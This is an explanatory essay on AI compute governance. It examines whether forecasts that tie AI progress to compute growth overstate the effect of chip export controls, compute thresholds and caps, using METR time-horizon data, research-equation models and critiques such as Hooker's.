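# Do compute-centric AI forecasts overstate what controlling compute can achieve?

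## Compute, forecasts and the means of controlling AI

Computing power, or compute, is the work that computer chips do when a company builds or runs an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. The leading AI developers use millions of chips, and only a few firms can make the most advanced ones. Governments can therefore try to steer AI by blocking chip sales, demanding reports from the heaviest users or limiting what developers do with the chips they have. How much these controls achieve depends on how closely progress in AI follows compute.

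If a government takes away half of a leading AI developer's chips, the growth rate of the developer's chip stock gives a first estimate of how much later it will reach a given capability. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had the equivalent of about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The figure a year earlier was about 384,000. OpenAI's capacity had grown about four and a half times in twelve months, and at that pace the company would make up the loss of half its chips in five and a half months. Other growth rates change the answer only a little. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) puts the growth of spending on compute at fourfold a year for Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and threefold for OpenAI. At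 those rates, making up the same loss would take six months and seven and a half months, respectively.

So the delay is roughly half a year, provided the loss happens once and growth then resumes as before. A government could instead leave the existing chips alone and slow the growth of the stock, say from four and a half times a year to a little over two. That would halve the exponential growth rate, so an amount of compute that was two years away would take four years to reach, and one that was five years away would take ten.

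A compute-centric forecast treats growth in compute as the main input that determines AI capability. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) forecasts the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes half the time. It compares a future in which OpenAI's compute keeps to its past trend with one in which its growth slows from about 2028, as the company's own spending projections implied. The time horizon reaches one month in 2029 in the first case and in 2033 in the second. The dates are illustrative, but a four-year gap makes compute look like a powerful means of controlling AI. Critics object that such forecasts give too little weight to better algorithms, better data and talented people. Defenders answer that better algorithms themselves come from experiments on large numbers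 of chips.

### What developers use compute for

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four inputs to AI: compute, data, algorithms and the skilled people who use the other three. For a phone's voice assistant, for example, the data are recordings of speech with their transcripts. The algorithms are the procedures for learning from those recordings, including the design of the model, a large set of adjustable numbers that stores what the system has learned. Compute carries out these procedures, and engineers choose the recordings, write the code and fix problems.

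Progress has come through more than one of these inputs. Around 2012, graphics chips let researchers train much larger neural networks, which began the present era of AI. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, followed in 2017. Sastry and colleagues note that its inventors used about as much data and compute as earlier researchers had. The inputs also differ in how well a government can withhold them. A chip is a physical object in one place, whereas anyone with a copy of a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model can easily make another.

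Developers use compute in three ways. The first is training, which produces the model. For the voice assistant, chips process the recordings and adjust the model's numbers until its transcripts are correct. Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce one model. For a language model, it includes pre-training, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and post-training, which turns the result into a useful assistant.

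Developers also run experiments, mostly before the final training run. The voice assistant's engineers might train two small versions, one with recordings from noisy streets and one without, to find out whether the noise helps. Experiment compute is the computation used for such research runs, excluding the final training run. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as when somebody asks the assistant about tomorrow's weather. Inference-time compute is the computation this takes, and a developer can increase it to get better answers. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes this effect in the institute's tests on cybersecurity tasks.

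A government that halves a developer's chips does not decide which of these uses shrinks, and the developer's next model may be no smaller. *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) compares a number of operations to a distance, which takes more or less time to cover depending on the vehicle. With half the chips, a training run that would have taken three months takes six and produces the same model.

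The developer can also move chips over from other work, of which there is usually a lot. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only some $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. Inference cost OpenAI another $1.8 billion, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected, so final training runs took about 7% of the combined spending. Denain and Wu put final runs at 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, against 9.6% at OpenAI. Because these are shares of spending, and chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments, final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations performed.

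Given figures like these, a developer that lost half its chips could keep its next training run at full size by cutting its experiments or turning customers away. Turning customers away would reduce its revenue. Cutting experiments would leave it knowing less about which ideas work, and the resulting delay is much harder to estimate than the time it would take to replace the chips.

### Effective compute

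To add up the benefits of more chips and better algorithms, forecasters convert both into one quantity. If a new algorithm reaches the same result with half the compute, it is worth a factor of two; Epoch AI calls that factor a compute-equivalent gain. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic gain

Suppose a developer trained last year's model with 10²⁵ FLOP. This year it trains a new model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and algorithms that are three times as efficient. The new model has an effective compute of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is how much compute the developer would have needed to match it with last year's algorithms.

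Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed capability as methods and data improve. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at about 3.5-fold a year. If OpenAI's chip stock and training compute both grow 4.5-fold a year, and its algorithms improve 3.5-fold, its effective compute grows almost sixteenfold. It would then take three months to make up for losing half its compute, rather than the five and a half months it would take without algorithmic progress.

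But the shorter delay holds only if algorithms keep improving at the same pace with half the chips. If researchers need chips to run the experiments that improve algorithms, losing chips slows that progress too, and the delay grows again. Much of the disagreement over compute controls is about whether algorithmic progress depends on such experiments.

The multiplication is also crude, because it gives an improvement the same value at every scale. That is about right for layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range. It sped up small networks in 2016 and is still widely used. Epoch AI distinguishes it from innovations whose benefit depends on how much compute a developer has.

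### Export controls, thresholds and caps

Export controls are government limits on selling advanced chips, and the machines that make them, to certain countries. They are meant to leave developers in those countries with fewer or worse chips, so that they build weaker models, build them later, or run fewer copies. They limit the supply of chips, but not what developers do with the chips they already have.

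A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. A law might require anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to notify a regulator and test the model for dangerous abilities. Thresholds are meant to cover the few developers whose models could do the most harm without burdening everyone else. A developer may exceed the threshold if it meets these duties. It matters a good deal which compute counts towards the threshold. Denain and Wu point out that people who discuss thresholds often mean the final training run alone, which leaves out most of the compute a developer uses for research.

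A compute cap limits how much compute a developer may use for training or research. It is a tool for pacing, which means deliberately delaying when AI of a given capability is developed. Pacing became an active political issue in the summer of 2026, when more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*).

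A cap can limit how developers use their compute without reducing how much they have. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that from January 2027 developers put no more than 15% of their compute into research that makes models more capable, and use the rest for purposes such as serving customers and safety work. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly speed up AI research itself, by a year.

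A pacing rule could limit things other than compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November 2026 that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before post-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal on Anthropic's behalf but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Pretraining loss does not reflect what a model learns in post-training. A rule could also make developers do their research with models that are some months old. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare this approach with a cap on AI R&D compute and judge the cap about as good or slightly better.

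### Four kinds of leverage

Governance leverage is how much a restriction on compute changes the speed, spread or oversight of AI. There are four kinds, and an argument that is sound for one can fail for another.

*Delaying the frontier* means postponing the date when anyone first reaches a given capability. Only a restriction that binds the leading developer can do this. If it binds only the leader, the delay lasts at most until the runner-up reaches that capability.

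*Holding back a rival* means lengthening the time by which a particular follower trails the leader. That lag depends on the follower's chips and on its access to the leader's work. The follower can pick up ideas from publications and rumors, or use distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI doubts that such borrowing can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a fresh training run, while the leader moved further ahead.

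Lifland and colleagues argue that if American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would too, because they would have weaker models to distil from and worse algorithms to steal. The frontier would then move more slowly, but the gap between the two countries might hardly change.

*Keeping a capability scarce* means limiting how many people and organisations have it once somebody does. Better algorithms make this steadily harder. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, imagine three developers with different budgets. As efficiency improves, the biggest spender is the first to reach a given capability. Further improvement makes that capability affordable for a developer with a moderate budget, though by then the biggest spender has a much better model. Restricting compute can slow this spread, but stopping it requires continually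 tightening the restriction.

Frontier AI capabilities currently spread quickly. In a review of its 2025 findings, Epoch AI concluded that they are likely to be widely available in less than a year. The lag in cybersecurity skills was shorter in October 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the best open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

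*Identifying whom to oversee* means finding out which developers are building the most powerful models, so that a regulator knows whom to question and whose models to test. It does not require slowing AI development. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic has called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

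Export controls can widen a leading developer's lead over a rival without delaying a capability's first appearance or making it scarcer. Suppose the leader is in the country that imposes the controls and will reach some capability in January 2028, and a foreign rival would have followed in July. The controls cut the rival's supply of chips, so it now needs until January 2029, and its lag doubles from six months to twelve. The capability still first appears in January 2028, because the leader has kept all its chips. The controls may not make the capability any scarcer either. If somebody releases an open-weight model that has it in August 2028, the rival can download that model before it could train its own, and the controls will have delayed its access by only one month.

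## How forecasting models turn less compute into slower progress

When a developer loses chips, the forecast delay depends largely on where the forecaster assumes better algorithms come from. The same restriction can cause a delay more than twice as long under one assumption as under another.

### Three assumptions about better algorithms

The simplest assumption is that algorithmic improvements arrive with time. *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report Ajeya Cotra wrote for the foundation Open Philanthropy, uses comparisons with the human brain and evolution (the "anchors") to estimate how much compute it would take to train an AI system that transforms the economy. The estimated requirement then halves roughly every two to three years until it reaches a floor. Because this decline depends only on time, the requirement would fall just as fast if developers ran half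 as many experiments. In this model, a restriction can therefore delay AI only by reducing the compute available for training.

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), also for Open Philanthropy, models algorithmic progress as the result of research rather than a function of the date. Researchers' labour and the compute for their experiments together produce better algorithms. More of one can partly make up for less of the other, and each further gain takes more effort than the last. As AI systems improve, they take over some of the researchers' tasks and so add to the labour. GATE, a model of AI and the economy that Epoch AI published in 2025, likewise treats better software as the product of research that has to be funded. In models like these, a developer that loses chips improves its algorithms more slowly, though its researchers' labour partly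 makes up for the lost compute.

In a November 2025 model by Whitfill and colleagues, experiment compute alone determines how fast algorithms improve, and the number of researchers has no effect. This is a good approximation if developers have more ideas than chips to test them on, since another researcher would then add little. It also keeps the mathematics simple, though Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that it is contestable. The assumption rules out a software-only singularity, a runaway process in which AI systems keep improving their own algorithms without needing more chips.

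### From compute growth to longer tasks

The forecasting model predicts the time horizon, Y. METR, the research organisation that devised this measure, tests AI models on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and has timed skilled professionals on most of them. It then fits a curve relating an AI model's chance of success to the time a task takes people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI model can complete. The AI model usually finishes them several times faster than a person would, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

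Three more quantities enter the model: training compute, C; experiment compute, E; and the algorithmic gain, A. Effective compute is A × C, and the first equation makes the time horizon depend on it:

Y = F(A × C)

F can be almost any smooth function at this stage.

The second equation describes research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which algorithms improve, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much more experiment compute increases that speed. If λ is 1, doubling experiment compute doubles the speed. The exponent β (beta) determines how quickly new ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve. Economists have used equations of this form since the 1990s to describe how research drives economic growth.

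Dividing both sides by A turns the speed of improvement into a growth rate:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

Experiments push the growth rate up and past progress pushes it down. Suppose experiment compute grows steadily. If algorithms improve very fast, the bottom of the fraction outgrows the top and progress slows. If they improve very slowly, the top outgrows the bottom and progress picks up. The growth rate settles where top and bottom grow equally fast:

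growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Because compute has been growing so quickly, Whitfill and colleagues expect half of any departure from this balance to disappear within months.

The next step goes back to the time horizon. Let ε (epsilon) be the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, so

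growth rate of Y = ε × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A)

If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of the compute a developer spends on research and development (R&D), then C and E both grow at the same rate as the total. Putting the result for A into the last equation gives

growth rate of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of R&D compute

Whitfill and colleagues observe that from 2019 to 2025 the time horizon grew at a steady rate and R&D compute grew at a roughly steady rate. If both growth rates were constant, ε must have been constant too. That makes F a power law, so every doubling of effective compute lengthens the time horizon by the same factor. If ε stays constant in future, the time horizon's growth rate will remain proportional to that of compute, so halving compute's growth rate will halve the time horizon's.

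The paper puts ε at about 0.454, so doubling effective compute makes the time horizon about 1.4 times as long, and a tenfold increase makes it about 2.8 times as long. An earlier estimate for OpenAI puts λ/β at about 0.95. With these values, the time horizon should grow about 0.89 times as fast as R&D compute. This is close to what OpenAI's data show for 2018 to 2025, when the two grew at nearly the same rate.

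But the record cannot show that experiments caused the algorithmic progress. The time horizon would also have grown steadily if algorithms had improved by a fixed factor every year, regardless of how developers used their chips. Because compute rose steadily throughout, both explanations fit the past equally well. Their forecasts differ only when compute growth changes.

### What the Llama and Qwen models can test

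Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model, the assumption that ε is constant. They needed language models that differed in training compute but had the same algorithms, so they used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families that each come in several sizes. If ε is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute within each family, and the slope should be the same in both.

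For Llama, they measured time horizons directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. For the other model families, they estimated time horizons from existing benchmark scores. They fitted a single slope to the resulting 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation that the starting levels left unexplained (R² = 0.906).

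The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. Meta trained all three sizes of Llama, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, on the same text, so the ratio of text to parameters varied, which may explain the flattening. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this by replacing each model's actual training compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same pretraining loss, which raised the R² to 0.949.

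This is reasonable evidence that the time horizon follows a power law. The data cover a roughly 10,000-fold range of training compute, but they come from only two families, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the result decisive. The data provide no evidence about the research equation, which is the reason the projected delays are so long. The algorithms within each family are the same by design, so the comparison cannot show whether more experiments would have improved the algorithms faster.

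### The projected delays

To make a forecast, Whitfill and colleagues multiply the expected growth rate of compute by the historical ratio of time-horizon growth to compute growth. They reconstructed OpenAI's past compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For the years to 2030, they used the company's spending projections, reported by the news site *The Information*, then held growth at its 2029–2030 rate. They also assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate.

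With the slowdown from about 2028, models would first complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, four years later than the old trend would suggest. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

The delay is seven years for 80% reliability rather than the four for 50% because models reach 80% on one-month tasks well after they reach 50%, so more of the progress towards it falls in the years of slow growth. If growth halves at the start of 2028, a milestone that was due at the start of 2029 slips by one year, because the last year of progress now takes two. A milestone that was due at the start of 2032 slips by four years. The longest delays are therefore for the most distant capabilities, which also require forecasters to extrapolate furthest.

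This scenario doesn't require a government to act. Epoch AI had argued earlier in 2025 that compute growth would slow because bigger projects take longer to build. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes around half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and using its results. Investors would also wait to see returns before paying for the next increase. OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar computing cluster around 2030 at the growth rate Epoch AI then estimated for it, but the longer waits would delay that to about 2035.

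In the Whitfill model, only the growth rate of compute matters, so an export control or a cap that slowed a developer's compute growth as much as these building times do would produce the same delay.

### How sensitive the forecast is

The flattening in the Llama and Qwen data might mean that extra compute lengthens the time horizon less and less. When Whitfill and colleagues let ε fall as compute grows, their curve fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, and the delays become longer. AI becomes able to do week-long tasks seven years late instead of two. With diminishing returns, each milestone requires more compute, so more of the remaining progress falls in the years when compute grows slowly. The paper's main forecast therefore understates the delay if returns are diminishing and overstates it if they are increasing.

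An appendix adds researchers back into the model, making the research input E^(1−α) × L^α, where L is research labour and α (alpha) is its weight relative to experiments. Whitfill and colleagues put α at about 0.67, using the same earlier estimate for OpenAI, and assume that the company's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then reduces time-horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%.

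The effect is surprisingly small for a model in which labour counts for twice as much as experiments. One reason is that slower growth in training compute slows progress directly, whatever happens to research. Another is that OpenAI's compute has grown much faster than its staff, so experiments still account for a large share of the growth in research input. The result would change if research labour began to grow much faster than 1.6-fold a year.

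Whitfill and colleagues give too little attention to their assumption that training and experiments keep fixed shares of compute. They show that the model would also work if compute were instead split in proportion to how much each contributes to effective compute, and they call both conditions plausible. But elsewhere they put training at only a tenth of R&D compute, and with λ/β close to 1, a proportional split would be about half and half. So the forecast depends on the shares staying fixed, and a developer short of chips has good reason to change them.

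Suppose a developer raises training's share of its compute from a tenth to a fifth. Training compute doubles, while experiment compute falls by only a ninth. With λ/β at 0.95, its algorithms eventually end up about 11% less efficient than they would have been, but its effective compute is still 1.8 times as high. The developer cannot repeat this for long, because it will run out of experiment compute to move, but the shift could hide the effect of a restriction for a while. Epoch AI estimated that by shifting compute towards training, leading developers could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for one or two more years after growth in their total compute had slowed.

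### A worked example

If a developer's training and experiment compute both grow fourfold a year while its algorithms improve threefold a year, its effective compute grows twelvefold a year. A thousandfold gain then takes 2.8 years. A restriction that reduces compute growth to twofold a year halves compute's exponential growth rate.

If algorithms improve with time, they still get three times better each year. Effective compute then grows sixfold a year, and the thousandfold gain takes 3.9 years. If algorithms depend on experiment compute alone, their growth rate halves too. They improve about 1.7-fold a year (the square root of three), effective compute grows about 3.5-fold, and the gain takes 5.6 years. The same restriction therefore delays the developer by 1.1 years under the first assumption and 2.8 years under the second.

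A model that includes both researchers and experiments gives a result in between. With α at 0.67 and staff growing 1.6-fold a year, as in the appendix, experiments account for about 60% of algorithmic progress before the restriction. Halving the growth of compute therefore slows algorithmic progress by about 30%, and the gain takes 4.7 years.

| What improves the algorithms | Thousandfold gain, compute growing 2x a year | Thousandfold gain, compute frozen |
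|---|---|---|
| Time | 3.9 years | 6.3 years |
| Researchers and experiments | 4.7 years | about 15 years |
| Experiments alone | 5.6 years | 56 years if β = 0.5; about 900 years if β = 1 |

The 5.6-year figure slightly overstates the delay because it is based on the assumption that algorithmic progress slows on the day the restriction begins. In the research equation, progress slows gradually, as ideas become harder to find and experiments don't increase fast enough to compensate. If β is 1, the developer reaches the thousandfold gain after about five years.

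In a full freeze, the developer keeps using its chips as before but gets no more. If algorithms improve with time, they would still get three times better every year and deliver the whole thousandfold gain in 6.3 years. If the model includes researchers, a growing staff would keep progress going at a slower but steady rate.

If experiments are the only input, algorithms still improve during a freeze because the existing chips can keep running new experiments, but the percentage gain shrinks each year. With β at 1, a fixed amount of experiment compute adds the same absolute amount to A each year. If A starts at 1, it reaches about 2.1 after one year, 3.2 after two and 4.3 after three, so algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 2.1 in the first year, 1.5 in the second and 1.3 in the third. In the tenth year, it grows by about 10%.

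The 900 years in the table is not a reliable estimate, since it falls to 56 years if β is 0.5. We can infer only the ratio λ/β from steady growth in the past, but the effect of a freeze depends on β itself. A model with this research equation can therefore give a fairly definite estimate for a modest slowdown but almost none for a long freeze, even though that is where it shows compute controls having the largest effect.

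### The acceleration of 2026

The model assumes that the time horizon grows steadily, but its growth has sped up. In METR's original data, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. At that rate the time horizon becomes about ten times as long each year, compared with 3.3 times before.

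The doubling time had begun to shorten before 2026. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to that point. The new figure is equivalent to about 110 days.

Some of this could be an artefact of measurement. METR has changed its tasks as models improved, and it warned in January that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. At that point it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. But the errors would have to be very large to explain a doubling time that has fallen by almost half. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time moved by less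 than 10% in every variation. The time horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The true doubling time could also be different if METR's more skilled professionals tended to get the harder tasks, which remains untested.

If compute growth had also accelerated, the Whitfill model could explain the new trend. OpenAI's R&D compute and time horizon had grown at nearly the same rate until 2025, so R&D compute would now have to grow about tenfold a year. The available figures are far lower. OpenAI's chip capacity grew about 4.5-fold in 2025, but frontier training compute had already been growing four- to fivefold a year before then. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold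 a year since 2024, more slowly than in a surge during 2023.

Chip sales do not show how much compute went into training, and a developer could have increased its training runs faster than its chip stock. There is more direct evidence for Anthropic, where a METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining data on training compute, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. The size of the acceleration is less certain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the choice of benchmarks. Outsiders also cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the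 evidence that the team had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

These figures make it unlikely that compute growth alone produced the acceleration. The time horizon can grow faster while compute growth stays much the same, so the two growth rates are no longer strictly proportional. But the figures don't show that compute has stopped mattering, because compute was still growing several-fold a year during the acceleration, and nobody has observed what would have happened if that growth had slowed.

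The acceleration also changes the illustrative dates. On METR's new and harder tasks, the best public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours. A one-month time horizon, about 167 working hours, is fewer than three doublings away, and models will reach it in the second half of 2027 if the current trend holds. OpenAI's compute growth was not due to slow until about 2028, so the slowdown would delay only progress beyond one-month tasks.

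### When AI systems do the research

A model that includes research labour can account for the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance explains about 80% of Anthropic's current speed-up, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates how much help Anthropic's researchers would need for this to be true. If overall progress doubles while training compute grows no faster than before, algorithmic progress must more than double. Cotra puts the factor at two to three, allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

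Labour is only one of the inputs to that progress. If experiment compute is equally important and has not accelerated, a two- to threefold speed-up requires the square of that increase in labour, or four- to ninefold. Faster research also makes ideas harder to find sooner, which raises the requirement further. Cotra estimates that labour must rise about tenfold, but stresses that much higher or lower values are plausible. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

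Research labour on this scale is very different from a staff that grows 1.6-fold a year, and it changes the effect of restricting compute. A developer that loses chips can keep its human researchers at work, but it can run fewer AI researchers. Whitfill and colleagues show that if labour and compute slow down together, the original result returns and the growth of the time horizon falls in full proportion to the growth of compute. They were thinking of investors who pay for both staff and chips, but the link is more direct for AI researchers because they run on the chips.

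However, the number of AI researchers need not grow in proportion to the number of chips. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold while their raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Better algorithms can also reduce the compute each AI researcher needs or make it more capable. If those gains are large enough, research could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, a scenario called a software-only singularity, which Whitfill and colleagues exclude. Restricting compute growth would then delay progress much less than their model projects. But the delay could still be long if AI researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, no matter how many researchers a developer can run.

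## The case that these models exaggerate what controls achieve

Critics of compute controls think that a developer short of chips has more ways around the shortage than these forecasts allow. At its strongest, their argument has four steps:

1. Other inputs can replace compute. With better data, better algorithms or better engineers, a developer can build an equally capable model with fewer operations.
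2. Governments find those inputs much harder to restrict than chips.
3. A developer that cannot get chips puts more effort into the inputs it can get.
4. So a forecast that holds the other inputs fixed, or ties their growth to compute, overstates what a restriction achieves.

If all this is right, controls do less to delay the frontier, hold back a rival or keep a capability scarce.

How far other inputs can replace compute depends on the size of the cut. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, a developer that loses half its research compute can maintain its pace of software progress with 76% more research labour, which AI assistance might supply. But the formula may overstate how easily labour can replace compute. Forethought's *Will Compute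 Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses a more general formula, in which a parameter, ρ (rho), sets how easily one input can replace another. If ρ is below zero, the scarcer input limits output no matter how much of the other is added. At a ρ of −1, with equal weights and the two inputs initially in balance, even an unlimited number of researchers could only double output.

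The claim that other inputs are harder to restrict has better support. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had been undergraduates in China. Contracts can stop researchers from passing on particular secrets, but not from taking their general know-how to their next employer.

Critics who argue that scarcity spurs innovation usually point to DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose cheaply trained models startled investors in January 2025. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) concluded that "scarcity fosters innovation." One company's success can't show what it would have done with more chips, but an older export control allows a proper comparison. In 2007 the United States restricted sales to China of 59 categories of goods with military uses, after removing 18 others from the draft list. *Export Controls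 and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only the goods removed from the list. The restricted firms raised their research spending by 49% and their patent applications by 41%.

So scarcity pushes firms towards research. But the same firms' imports of the controlled goods from all countries fell by 55%, so other foreign suppliers did not make up for the lost American ones. Patents and spending are also measures of effort, and a firm can increase both and still fall behind.

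### Hooker on compute and risk

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker made the first full case against relying on compute. Her paper is about compute thresholds rather than forecasts or chip sales. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and the European Union's AI Act set another at 10²⁵. Neither threshold came with a justification. Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", so no fixed threshold will reliably identify the dangerous models.

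A model's capability depends on more than its training compute. Developers can remove duplicates and poor material from their data and train on less of it. They can teach a finished model to follow instructions, connect it to a search engine or let it work longer on each problem, all with little or no extra training compute. A new architecture can change how much capability a given amount of compute produces, as the Transformer did. On one public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 39% to 77% in two years. Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

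These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem, because they measure parameters rather than compute. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 22 times as much text takes about as much compute as training one with 180 billion. The smaller models that win also tend to be newer. A new small model beating an old large one is good evidence that a fixed threshold goes out of date, but not that developers with more compute have lost their advantage over others working at the same time.

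Hooker is more convincing when she argues that a FLOP count leaves out information relevant to risk. Two models with the same training compute fall in the same risk tier even if only one of them has had safety training. Researchers can predict pretraining loss from compute fairly well but are much worse at predicting when a particular ability will appear. The executive order's separate threshold of 10²³ FLOP for biological models illustrates both problems. At least one model exceeded it sixfold without presenting a clearly different risk, and a developer could avoid the threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

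This argument challenges one kind of leverage, identifying whom to oversee, and defenders of thresholds had already conceded part of it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", unfit to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends it as a first filter, with capability tests to follow. That works only if the filter misses few dangerous models, because the ones it misses go untested. Catching harmless models matters less, since the tests will clear them. Events have favoured Hooker on this point. Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, so the executive order's threshold would have missed them.

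Hooker proposes that regulators rank models on an index of several measures, which could still include compute, and scrutinise the top 5% to 10% each year. Later work has strengthened the case for a moving threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will have passed 10²⁶, which could overwhelm a regulator. A fixed threshold can therefore catch too many models and still miss some dangerous ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats Hooker's argument and adds that fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training.

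Hooker's later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, argues that compute has an uncertain and changing relationship with performance, not only with risk. That bears on the forecasts, which assume that a given increase in effective compute produces a predictable gain. But the essay relies on some of the same pairs of small and large models, so the same doubts apply.

### From a bottleneck to a measure of danger

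Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that American policy slid from the claim that "compute is a practical bottleneck for frontier research" to treating compute as "a proxy for weaponization risk". The first claim rested on scaling laws, the regular improvement that researchers observed as they trained larger models on more data. The second took hold after policy analysts noticed that chips, unlike data or ideas, come from a few factories and pass through customs. Biden's executive order cited the risk of biological, chemical and cyber attacks, but it used training compute to determine which models its rules covered.

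Their counterexamples are weapons that need very little compute. Ukraine's military uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on devices roughly 14 times less powerful than an Nvidia H200 chip. Researchers have also found that AI systems built for drug discovery can generate thousands of potentially lethal compounds. Restrictions on the largest training runs would not affect either kind of system.

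Export controls and caps, however, can work even if compute is a poor measure of danger. If chips are a bottleneck for frontier research, a rival with fewer of them will build its frontier models later, however many small targeting models its army has. A cap delays the developers it covers in the same way. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) cites the historian Chris Miller, who traces the 2022 chip controls to this bottleneck claim, in the form of a conclusion by White House officials that advanced chips "would drive progress in artificial intelligence".

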